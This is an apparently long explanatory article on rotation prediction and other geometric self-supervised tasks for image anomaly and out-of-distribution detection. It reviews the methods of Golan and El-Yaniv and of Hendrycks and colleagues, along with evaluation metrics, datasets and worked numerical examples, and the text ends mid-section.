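# Rotation prediction and other self-supervised auxiliary tasks for anomaly detection

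## Anomaly detection and self-supervised tasks: the background

Anomaly detection is the task of identifying inputs that do not belong with the data a system was trained on. A factory camera may photograph a scratched part, or a medical classifier may receive a scan showing a disease absent from its training data. The system should then raise an alarm or request human help, but neural networks rarely do so by default and often give a confident wrong answer instead. One family of methods, dating from 2018, trains a network on a task made from the images themselves, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated, and uses the network's performance on a new image as evidence of whether that image is familiar. The task is called auxiliary because researchers want its side effect on the network and have no use for the answers. It is also self-supervised, meaning that a program generates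 the training labels automatically from the data.

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, illustrate the problem with an example in which every training photograph shows a dog. The detector must flag everything else, including cats and trucks it has never seen, while accepting dogs of unfamiliar breeds and in unfamiliar poses. An ordinary classifier doesn't help because, with only one label, it can meet its training objective by labeling every input "dog". Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this failure and note that it occurs in one well-known one-class network, which maps all images to a single point after enough training.

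### Settings and datasets

Images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution and count as normal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside that source, usually from a class the network did not see in training. The dog example belongs to the one-class setting, where a single class is normal and every other class is an anomaly at test time. Researchers usually take a dataset with several classes, treat each class as normal in turn, and average the results.

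In the labelled multi-class setting, the network trains on several classes with their labels, and the anomalies come from other classes or other datasets. The detector is normally added to a working classifier. The unlabelled multi-class setting uses the same images without the labels, so the normal data are varied and the network has no guidance on how to group them. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) tested their method, which contrasts images with rotated copies of themselves, in all three settings. Many other studies cover only one, and a gain in one setting may not carry over to the others. Image size and style alone may be enough to detect anomalies from a different dataset, but they help little when the anomalies come from the same dataset as the normal class.

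A few datasets recur throughout this literature:

- **CIFAR-10** holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, horse and truck, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, which form 20 superclasses. It shares no class with CIFAR-10, though its pickup trucks come close to the other set's trucks.
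- **ImageNet** is a much larger collection of photographs at ordinary resolution. Its standard version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images.
- **Subsets of ImageNet** keep the cost of experiments down: ImageNet-200 and Tiny ImageNet have 200 classes each, the latter at 64 by 64 pixels, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, chose 30 classes for one-class tests.

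How hard a test is depends heavily on the anomalies. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data closely, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near for a detector trained on CIFAR-10, because they also show specific objects. They count handwritten digits, house numbers (the SVHN dataset), textures and scenes as far. ImageNet-1K covers too many kinds of object for its test sets to be sorted by content in this way, so they call a test set near if existing detectors do badly on it. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a more direct measure, following earlier work by Winkens and colleagues. Several classifiers learn the known classes and the outlier classes together, and the outliers are considered nearer if the classifiers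 give more probability to a known class when shown one.

Test sets can also contain images wrongly labelled as anomalies. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet-1K and found that 59.5% of those from Places, a collection of scenes, showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked as making an error. Their replacement, NINCO, consists of 5,879 images that they checked individually, and it is now one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

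### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, a number that is higher when the input looks less like the training data. It flags the input as anomalous when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Some papers, including Golan and El-Yaniv's, use a normality score instead, and reversing its sign turns it into an anomaly score.

Detectors are usually compared by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures the quality of the scores without depending on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose two normal images score 0.1 and 0.4, and three anomalies score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a normal image with an anomaly, and the anomaly scores higher in all but one, where the normal image scores 0.4 and the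 anomaly 0.3. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

An AUROC below 50% means that the scores tend to rank normal images as more anomalous than the anomalies, which happens more often than one might expect. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. This makes results easy to compare, but it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. If one input in a thousand is an anomaly, most of the alarms from a detector with an excellent AUROC may still be false.

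Papers often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, which measures performance at one strict threshold. Lower is better. The name is used for two different quantities. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as the positives, as OpenOOD does, and so reports the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positives and report the share of anomalies accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. This second convention is still in use, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). On the five toy scores above, catching all three anomalies means also flagging the normal image at 0.4, a rate of 50%. Accepting both normal images means also accepting the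 anomaly at 0.3, a rate of 33%. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because swapping which class is positive and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

### Detectors before rotation prediction

The simplest anomaly detector for a trained classifier is its own confidence. The classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with its negative as the anomaly score. The MSP is badly misleading as a measure of certainty because the softmax uses an exponential, which turns small differences in the raw outputs into near-certainty. The paper's digit classifier was on average 91% confident when shown pure noise. But it tended to be even more confident on real digits,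 so the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the score separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

The MSP baseline is still competitive with later methods. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that it scores 88.0% on near-OOD anomalies for CIFAR-10, 80.3% for CIFAR-100 and 83.3% for ImageNet-200. RMDS, a later method in the same comparison, scores less than two points higher on CIFAR-10 and slightly lower on the other two. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detectors struggle to beat MSP consistently on ImageNet-1K. But MSP needs class labels, and in the one-class setting a softmax over a single class always outputs 100%.

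Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a large separate collection of real outliers as well as its labelled images. The loss is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled images plus λ (0.5 for images) times a second term, which pushes the classifier's probabilities for the outliers towards being equal across all classes. The test anomalies include none of these outliers. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the MSP score from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet. However, the outliers have to be realistic and diverse. Normal images with added noise did not work as outliers, and CIFAR-10 images hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

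Without labels or outliers to train on, the natural approach was to model the normal data directly. Reconstruction methods train a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild normal images, and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The error should be larger for content that was absent from the training images. Related methods search for the closest image that a generative network can produce, or measure the density around an image's compressed code. By 2018 these methods had worked tolerably on simple pictures, such as clothing on a plain background, but poorly on natural photographs. In Golan and El-Yaniv's comparison, four detectors built on autoencoders, energy models or generative networks averaged between 53.1% and 62.4% AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10. One of them scored 37.8% with trucks as the normal class, which means it usually rated a random other object as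 more normal than a random truck. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, the four detectors averaged between 47.7% and 52.5%, about the 50% that guessing would give.

Part of the trouble is that pixel error has little to do with what a picture shows. Salehi and colleagues point out that shifting a perfect reconstruction by a single pixel produces a large error. Bouman and Heskes (2025) also showed, in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all normal data. A linear autoencoder can do this because it reconstructs every point on a flat subspace of the possible images without error, however far that point is from the training examples.

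Density models, which seemed like the principled alternative, estimate how probable each image is under the training distribution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds on CIFAR-10, and all of them assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they had trained on. One model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode held-out CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for house numbers (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found the same reversal when they used a density model to detect house numbers, which gave an AUROC of 15.8%.

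Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to simple statistics. When two datasets have about the same mean, the gap in average log-likelihood between the new data and the training data is roughly

½ Tr[H(Σ_new − Σ_train)],

where H is the curvature of the model's log-density around that mean and each Σ is a covariance matrix, a record of how much the pixels vary. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images in every colour channel, so the difference of covariances is negative on the terms that matter. For the simplified model they analysed, the curvature is negative too. The product is then positive whatever weights the model has learned, and house numbers come out as more likely. Turning any image greyer, which shrinks its variance, also raised its likelihood. The models had captured smoothness and contrast, and a detector of non-dogs needs something closer to the idea of a dog.

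### Rotation prediction

A promising source of such features came from work with a different aim. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, wanted networks to learn useful features without human labelling. Earlier researchers had set networks to colour in grey photographs or solve jigsaw puzzles. Gidaris and colleagues made four copies of each image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and trained a network to say which was which. The program that turns the image knows the answer, so the labels cost nothing. Write R_r(x) for image x turned by angle r, and p(r | R_r(x)) for the probability that the network gives to the correct angle. The loss is

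L(x) = −¼ Σ_r log p(r | R_r(x)),

summed over the four angles. This is ordinary four-way classification.

The argument for rotation prediction is that a network cannot tell whether a picture is upside down without some representation of what it depicts. It has to find the main object, recognise its type, and compare its orientation with the usual one for that type. A program can produce quarter turns by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which leaves no blur or blank corners that could reveal the rotation. Maps of the network's activity showed that it was concentrated around eyes, noses, tails and heads, in roughly the same places as in a network trained to recognise objects. The argument fails for pictures that show only round objects, which look the same at every angle.

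Rotation networks learned features that were useful for classification. On CIFAR-10, Gidaris and colleagues froze the early layers of a rotation network, trained only the remaining layers with class labels, and classified 91.2% of test images correctly, against 92.8% for the same architecture trained with labels throughout. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where a classifier built on the last convolutional layer reached 43.8%, compared with 59.7% for full supervision and 36.0% for the best earlier method without labels. In a network of five blocks, features from the second block gave 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while features from the fifth gave only 50.4%, presumably because the last layers specialise in predicting rotation.

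This training does not involve anomalies. Two months later, Golan and El-Yaniv used the same kind of task to detect them, with 72 geometric transformations instead of four rotations, and later work had to explain why this should succeed. If a network trained on dogs predicts rotations by recognising heads and tails, it should do poorly on a truck turned on its side, and the low probability it gives to the correct angle can signal an anomaly. But the sky is above the ground in photographs of trucks too, so a network that relies on the sky may predict the truck's rotation correctly and fail to flag the image.

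## Golan and El-Yaniv (2018): recognising 72 geometric transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv combined the four rotations with mirror images and shifts to make 72 transformations, then trained a classifier on a single normal class to tell them apart. To judge a new image, their detector transforms it in all 72 ways and measures how well the classifier recognises each transformation. On natural photographs, this worked far better than the reconstruction methods of the time.

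### Building the classifier

Each transformation has three steps. It first flips the image horizontally or leaves it unchanged. It then shifts the image left, right or not at all by a quarter of its width, and up, down or not at all by a quarter of its height, which gives nine possible shifts. A reflection of the image fills any strip that a shift leaves empty. Finally, the transformation rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. There are 2 × 9 × 4 = 72 combinations, including the one that changes nothing.

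For each normal image x, the program makes 72 copies, applies a different transformation T_j to each, with j running from 0 to 71, and stores j as the label. This turns the 5,000 training photographs of dogs in CIFAR-10 into 360,000 labelled images. A standard image classifier with 72 outputs then learns to predict j, using the same kind of loss as a rotation network. One pass through the enlarged set takes 72 times as many steps as a pass through the originals, so Golan and El-Yaniv made only three passes, roughly equivalent to 200 passes through the originals. They kept the network small to save computation, although a larger one gave better results on CIFAR-10.

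### Two anomaly scores

Write y(z) for the list of 72 probabilities that the classifier outputs for an image z, and [y(z)]_j for the probability it gives to transformation j. The simple score is the average probability of the correct transformation:

n(x) = (1/72) Σ_j [y(T_j(x))]_j.

This is a normality score, so 1 − n(x) serves as the anomaly score.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier is trained on only the four rotations. Given the four rotated copies of a normal image, it assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93 to the correct rotations. Their mean is 0.925, so the anomaly score is 0.075. For an anomaly, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.45 and an anomaly score of 0.55. Uniform guessing would give every rotation 0.25, for a score of 0.75. The classifier still does better than guessing on the anomaly, but the detector works as long as the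 classifier does even better on normal images.

The simple score ignores the other 71 probabilities in each output. It also relies on the classifier being confident about normal images, which fails if the normal class looks the same after a flip. The published version of the paper therefore has a second score that uses the whole output. For each transformation T_i, Golan and El-Yaniv collected the classifier's outputs on all the training images and fitted a Dirichlet distribution to them. This is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one, and its parameters α_i1 to α_i72 describe which outputs are usual for T_i. With its sign reversed, the score is

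a(x) = −Σ_i Σ_j (α_ij − 1) log [y(T_i(x))]_j.

Apart from a constant that is the same for every image, this is the negative log-likelihood of the 72 outputs, treated as independent.

For example, suppose there are only two transformations, leaving the image unchanged and mirroring it. Suppose also that the normal images are symmetric, so the classifier nearly always outputs (0.5, 0.5), and that the fitted parameters are both 50. An output of (0.5, 0.5) then adds 49 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 67.9 to the anomaly score, while an output of (0.9, 0.1) adds 49 × (0.105 + 2.303) = 118.0. The second output adds more because its confidence is unusual, even when the classifier is right. If 0.9 were the probability of the correct transformation, the simple score would rank the two outputs the other way round. *Dirichlet and Liouville-based normality scores for deep anomaly detection using transformations*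 later extended this approach to Liouville distributions, a broader family that includes the Dirichlet.

### Results with one normal class

Golan and El-Yaniv trained a new network for each normal class and tested it on images from every class in the dataset. They used the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 because its 100 classes have only 500 training images each. They also used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories, and CatsVsDogs, which has 25,000 photographs that they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. An earlier version of the paper used only the simple score, so its results can be compared with those of the Dirichlet score.

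| Dataset | Best earlier method | Simple score | Dirichlet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 63.1% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| CatsVsDogs | 52.5% | 87.9% | 88.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.8% | 91.1% | 93.5% |

All figures are mean AUROC. If nothing else changed between the two versions, the Dirichlet score adds between 0.8 and 2.4 points, and most of the improvement over earlier methods comes from the task itself.

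The best earlier method on CIFAR-10 was Deep SVDD, a network that gathers the features of normal images around a single point. On the other three datasets, the best was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classical method that draws a boundary around most of the training data. The SVMs had an unfair advantage because Golan and El-Yaniv chose the SVMs' settings to give the highest AUROC on the test, which is impossible when the anomalies are unknown. The new detector's success on CatsVsDogs is especially impressive because the only anomalies for a network trained on dogs are cats, which are hard to tell apart from dogs.

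Fashion-MNIST is a much weaker test. An SVM on raw pixels reached 92.8%, better than the transformation classifier with its simple score. Clothes on a plain background differ so much in outline that a detector can separate them without learning much about the image.

A reviewer of Golan and El-Yaniv's paper objected to using AUROC on data as unbalanced as the CIFAR-10 tests, where only one image in ten is normal. The published paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve with normal images as the positives, which is roughly the average share of normal images among those the detector accepts. On CIFAR-10, the transformation classifier still did better than the best SVM, averaging 52.7% against 27.6%, while accepting images at random would give about 10%. But it averaged only 28.9% on airplanes, and on Fashion-MNIST it did slightly worse than an SVM on autoencoder features,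 at 67.3% against 69.8%.

### Insects and other weak classes

Results varied widely by class. With the simple score, AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 73.8% for cats to 94.9% for horses. It was 87.6% for trucks, where one of the earlier detectors had done worse than chance. The range was wider on CIFAR-100, with 91.1% for trees and 90.5% for large man-made outdoor things, but only 63.0% for household electrical devices, 61.7% for insects and 58.3% for non-insect invertebrates. An SVM on raw pixels beat the new method on insects (64.4%) and non-insect invertebrates (65.0%).

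Golan and El-Yaniv blamed the diversity of these normal classes. Each superclass combines five kinds of object; the insect superclass, for example, contains bees, beetles, butterflies, caterpillars and cockroaches. A network trained on such a mixture has fewer shared features to learn. But diversity can't be the whole explanation, because one of the vehicle superclasses, which combines bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, reached 87.9%.

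Orientation probably matters as well. Buses and buildings are nearly always upright in photographs, but people often photograph beetles and spiders from above, with the animal facing in any direction. Even a network trained on these pictures may therefore not recognise a quarter turn reliably. If its predictions are uncertain for normal images, uncertainty about other images no longer helps to identify anomalies.

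### The digit experiments

Golan and El-Yaniv tested this reasoning on handwritten digits, using classifiers that distinguished only two transformations. They trained one classifier on 8s to tell originals from horizontal flips, which is difficult because an 8 looks much the same in a mirror. The resulting detector separated 3s from 8s with an AUROC of only 64.6%.

They then made 3 the normal digit and 8 the anomaly, and AUROC rose to 95.7%. A 3 opens to the left and its mirror image opens to the right, so a classifier trained on 3s can easily recognise a flip, but an 8 lacks this difference. In another test they again used 8 as the normal digit and 3 as the anomaly, but replaced the flip with a seven-pixel shift, which is as visible on an 8 as on any other digit. AUROC was then 91.9%.

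The poor result with 8s and flips supports a basic requirement of the method, that the transformation must be recognisable on normal data. The 95.7% result fits a further condition, that the transformation should be harder to recognise on anomalies.

The 91.9% AUROC is more surprising. A shift is as visible on a 3 as on an 8, and a classifier could detect it by checking where the ink is. Such a classifier would do equally well on both digits, giving an AUROC of about 50%. Since the AUROC was far higher, the classifier's confidence must have depended on the digit's shape, although the task did not require this. The same issue arises with the sky in photographs. The method depends on the network learning more about the normal class than it needs for the task.

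To see what a classifier had learned, Golan and El-Yaniv trained one on images of the digit 3, then changed the pixels of images of 0s in 200 small steps, each chosen to raise the normality score. The 0s came to resemble 3s, while real 3s changed little under the same procedure. This is good evidence that the score responds to the shape of a 3, at least for simple digits, but they showed only a few examples.

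### Anomalies that rotate like normal images

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, trained a rotation classifier on faces without glasses and treated faces with glasses as anomalies. The classifier's own score gave an AUROC of 51.4%, which is practically chance. Glasses don't change which way up a face is, so rotation was as easy to recognise on the anomalies as on the normal data.

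The network's features still contained some information about the glasses. Sohn and colleagues applied a kernel density estimate to these features, which scores an image by how close its features are to those of the training images. This raised the AUROC to 77.4%. They also compared the two scores on Golan and El-Yaniv's four datasets, where the density estimate improved the result from 86.8% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10, from 80.3% to 81.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 87.4% to 94.6% on Fashion-MNIST, with little change on CatsVsDogs (86.1% to 86.4%). So a rotation task can teach a network useful features even when its success at the task is a poor anomaly score.

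Sohn and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the score. For the rotation classifier on cats and dogs, these were sometimes parts of the background, such as the face of a person standing behind the animal. The maps from their own best method, which used contrastive features and a density estimate, tended to highlight the animal's face. A method can therefore achieve a respectable AUROC partly by using cues unrelated to the normal class.

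### Which transformations to use

Reviewers asked Golan and El-Yaniv how much each transformation contributed and whether a smaller or more varied set would be enough. Results from Sohn and colleagues partly answer this. Their classifier, which used only the four rotations, scored slightly higher than the 72-way classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but lower on CatsVsDogs and Fashion-MNIST. They also used a different network and anomaly score, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the flips and shifts, but it suggests that rotations account for much of the success on photographs.

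Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring images, sharpening them, and applying gamma correction (which makes the mid-tones lighter or darker) early on. They abandoned these non-geometric transformations because all of them made detection worse, though they gave no figures. They hypothesised that such changes can remove features the network needs to learn about the normal class, while geometric changes mostly preserve the spatial structure of the image.

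But filters can help when they suit the data. In *Transformation Based Deep Anomaly Detection in Astronomical Images*, Reyes and Estévez (2020) worked with alerts from two telescope surveys. The normal images showed real objects such as supernovae, and the anomalies were false alarms caused by misaligned images, faulty pixels and similar problems. These artefacts often have sharp edges, so Reyes and Estévez added a blurring filter and an edge-detecting filter to the shifted copies, making 99 transformations in total. AUROC rose from 87.3% to 90.8% on one survey and from 98.8% to 99.1% on the other. However, they chose the filters because they knew what the false alarms looked like, and that knowledge would not be available for truly unknown anomalies.

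They also tested directly whether each transformation was recognisable. Using only normal images, they trained a separate classifier for every pair of transformations, or 2,556 pairs for the original 72. If a classifier's accuracy was between 49% and 51%, no better than chance, they discarded one of the pair. A star has no right way up, and on both surveys this procedure removed every flip and rotation, leaving only the nine shifts. Scoring an image then took nine runs of the classifier instead of 72. The nine did better than the 72 on one survey (99.2% against 98.8%) and slightly worse on the other (86.5% against 87.3%), though the second difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On this second, harder survey, the method had little advantage even with all 72 transformations. Trained as in the original paper, the 72-way detector reached 85.6%, just below the 86.0% of an SVM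 on raw pixels.

Park, Jung and Teoh (2020), in *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection*, gave a short proof that the method fails when no transformation is recognisable. The proof assumes a set of K transformations in which each can be undone by one in the set, and applying two in a row is the same as applying a single one from the set. It also assumes that every transformed version of a normal image is itself normal. Then, for any normal image z, each transformation T_j turns some normal image into z, so z can appear in training with any of the K labels. If all these source images are equally common, the best prediction for z is 1/K for every label.

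The anomaly score in the proof is

s(x) = −Σ_k max_y p(y | T_k(x)),

the negative sum of the classifier's highest probabilities. It reaches its maximum when every probability is 1/K. All normal images therefore receive the highest possible anomaly score, and no anomaly can exceed it. Park and colleagues point to images of brain tissue and plankton as data with this kind of symmetry.

They consider the other versions of the score equivalent, but this is doubtful for the Dirichlet score. If the classifier outputs 1/K for every normal image, a confident prediction on an anomaly would count as unusual. The detector could therefore still work if the network happened to respond differently to anomalies, though it isn't trained to do so. The proof also doesn't strictly cover Golan and El-Yaniv's shifts, because a shift pushes part of the image out of the frame and so can't be undone. The telescope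 images fall between the two cases, because their flips and rotations were unrecognisable, but the classifier could still recognise a shift since each object sat at the centre of its image.

Data other than images may have no obvious counterpart to a rotation. Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues instead let a network learn the transformations, requiring that the transformed versions resemble the original and be easy to tell from one another.

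### A test with class labels

Golan and El-Yaniv also tried their task in the labelled multi-class setting. They trained a network to predict both the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the transformations, with a separate set of outputs for each. At test time they ignored the class outputs and used the simple transformation score. The anomalies were images from Tiny ImageNet, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The method reached an AUROC of 95.7%, against 92.1% for ODIN, a leading detector of the time.

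Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, a refinement of the MSP score, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the classifier's raw outputs by a large number before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to have more effect on in-distribution images. Liang and colleagues tuned both steps on 1,000 held-out anomalies from each test set. The transformation score needed no such tuning, so its 3.6-point lead is more impressive.

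However, the 92.1% came from the weaker of the two networks that Liang and colleagues tested, a Wide ResNet. Plain MSP already scored 91.0% on that network, so ODIN added little. With their other network, a DenseNet, ODIN reached 98.5% on the same anomalies, well above the transformation score. The test images were also flawed. Tack and colleagues later found that resizing had left artefacts in them, which a detector could pick up without recognising anything unfamiliar in the picture.

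## Hendrycks and colleagues (2019): adding rotation prediction to a classifier

When Golan and El-Yaniv trained one network to predict both classes and transformations, they ignored its class predictions at test time. The following year, Hendrycks and colleagues built a detector that uses both class and rotation predictions. An image gets a high anomaly score if the network's prediction of its class or rotation is uncertain. The group also improved the method for a single normal class and reported that it beat a detector trained on real outliers. Other researchers soon overturned that result by retraining the outlier detector on the same data and getting much higher scores.

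### Two heads on one network

An ordinary classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer, called a head, turns the features into class probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues added a second head, which takes the same features and outputs probabilities for the four rotations. The two heads train together, so the layers below them have to learn features that serve both tasks.

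Write p_class for the output of the class head and p_rot for the output of the rotation head. For an image x of class y, the training loss is

L(x, y) = −log p_class(y | x) − Σ_r log p_rot(r | R_r(x)),

where R_r(x) is again the image turned by angle r. The first term is the usual classification loss on the upright image, and the second adds up the rotation losses of the four copies. Training uses only in-distribution images, so unlike outlier exposure it needs no second collection of photographs.

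The loss in the detection experiment gives the rotation task a lot of weight, because each of the four copies counts as much as the class label. In their robustness experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the rotation loss over the four copies and multiplied it by 0.5, which gives each copy an eighth of that weight.

### The sign of the detection score

To score a new image, the detector runs the network on all four rotated copies. It uses the rotation head's output for every copy, but the class head's output only for the upright one. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the class head's confidence by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from U, the uniform distribution that gives every class the same probability. With K classes this is

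KL[U ‖ p_class] = −log K − (1/K) Σ_c log p_class(c | x).

The divergence is zero when the classifier assigns equal probability to all classes, and it grows as the classifier's predictions become more confident. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred it to the MSP score because it combines well with the rotation loss and, used alone, performs about as well as MSP.

The paper's formula for the anomaly score adds this divergence to the average rotation loss. That can't be right, because the two quantities point in opposite directions. A normal image should give a confident class prediction, and so a high divergence, but a low rotation loss. An anomaly should give a low divergence and a high rotation loss. For a score that is higher for anomalies, the divergence needs a minus sign:

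a(x) = −KL[U ‖ p_class] − ¼ Σ_r log p_rot(r | R_r(x)).

The second term is the average rotation loss, which is positive because the logarithm of a probability is negative.

Other work treats the divergence in the same way. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) derives detection scores from the divergence, assuming that predictions for unfamiliar data are closer to uniform. The *GradNormKL* detector in the pytorch-ood software library measures how steeply the divergence changes with the network's last-layer weights. It too reverses the sign so that higher values indicate anomalies.

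For a normal image, the class head of a three-class classifier might output 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the rotation head might give the correct angle probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93 across the four rotations. The divergence is 0.934 and the average rotation loss is 0.078, so the anomaly score is −0.934 + 0.078 = −0.856. For an anomaly, the class head might output 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rotation head might give the correct angles 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is then 0.070 and the rotation loss is 0.831, for a score of 0.761. With a plus sign in front of the divergence, the normal image would score 1.012 and the anomaly 0.901, so the detector would rank the normal image as more anomalous. The plus sign is presumably a slip in the text, since a detector that gave confident predictions higher anomaly scores would be unlikely to produce the paper's reported results.

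Even with the right sign, the two parts of the score are on different scales. The average rotation loss is 0 for perfect predictions and 1.39 for uniform guesses. The divergence depends heavily on how close to zero the unlikely classes are. If a ten-class classifier lowers its probability for each of nine classes from 0.001 to 0.0001, its confidence in the top class rises from 99.1% to 99.91% and the divergence rises by 2.07. That is more than the entire difference in rotation loss between perfect prediction and guessing. The score has no weight on either term, although adding one might have improved the detector.

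### Results on labelled CIFAR-10

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the two-headed network on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, tested it on eight sets of anomalies, and averaged the results over five runs. Three of the sets are synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each pixel value is randomly set to one of two extremes) and computer-generated blobs with sharp edges. The other five sets are photographs of textures, photographs of house numbers, two collections of scenes (Places365 and LSUN), and CIFAR-100. The baseline was an ordinary classifier with the MSP score. FPR95 here means the share of CIFAR-10 images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies.

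| Anomalies | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with rotation | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Rademacher noise | 97.5% | 99.1% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Blobs | 94.6% | 98.9% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Places365 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| LSUN | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
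| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

AUROC improved on all eight sets, but by very different amounts. When set to catch 95% of the house numbers, the baseline also flagged a quarter of normal images, while the rotation detector flagged fewer than 3%. For CIFAR-100, the set most similar to the normal images, the share of normal images flagged barely changed.

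AUROC can rise while FPR95 stays the same because FPR95 depends on the hardest anomalies. The threshold must be low enough to catch all but the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalies. The rotation detector ranked CIFAR-100 images better overall, but those that looked most like CIFAR-10 were about as hard to catch as before. A system that must catch nearly every anomaly would have gained almost nothing on this set.

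This pattern fits how the method works. Noise and many textures have no right way up, so the rotation head has few cues for predicting how they were rotated. Most CIFAR-100 photographs do have a right way up, and a rotation head trained on CIFAR-10 can probably identify it in many of them, which makes these anomalies look normal.

The paper's abstract stresses the gains on difficult anomalies close to the training data, but this experiment gives that claim little support. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the AUROC and a perfect 100% shrank by 29%, the smallest reduction of the eight, compared with 86% on house numbers. The one-class experiments, where normal images and anomalies belong to the same dataset, provide better evidence for near-OOD detection.

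It is also unclear which part of the method produced the improvement. The rotation detector differs from the baseline in its training, its measure of confidence, and the rotation loss added to its score. Hendrycks and colleagues give no result for a network trained with rotations but scored by its class head alone, so the gain could come from better features in the shared layers, from the extra evidence that the rotation head supplies at test time, or from both. If it came only from the features, the detector would need to run the network once per image instead of four times.

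Outlier exposure had raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 to 97.8%, but it was tested on a different selection of anomalies, so we can't use that figure to tell which method is better. Zhang and colleagues later retested rotation prediction on larger datasets, up to ImageNet-1K.

The auxiliary task also made classifiers more robust. Adding it to the standard defence raised accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4% on CIFAR-10 images that Hendrycks and colleagues had altered slightly to fool the network. On images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog, it raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%. When the training data contained deliberately wrong labels, it cut the average error from 27.4% to 21.8%.

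### Three heads for a single normal class

With only one normal class, there are no classes for a class head to distinguish, so Hendrycks and colleagues dropped it and made the geometric task harder. They rotated each image by one of the four angles, then shifted it eight pixels up, eight pixels down or not at all, and did the same horizontally, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations.

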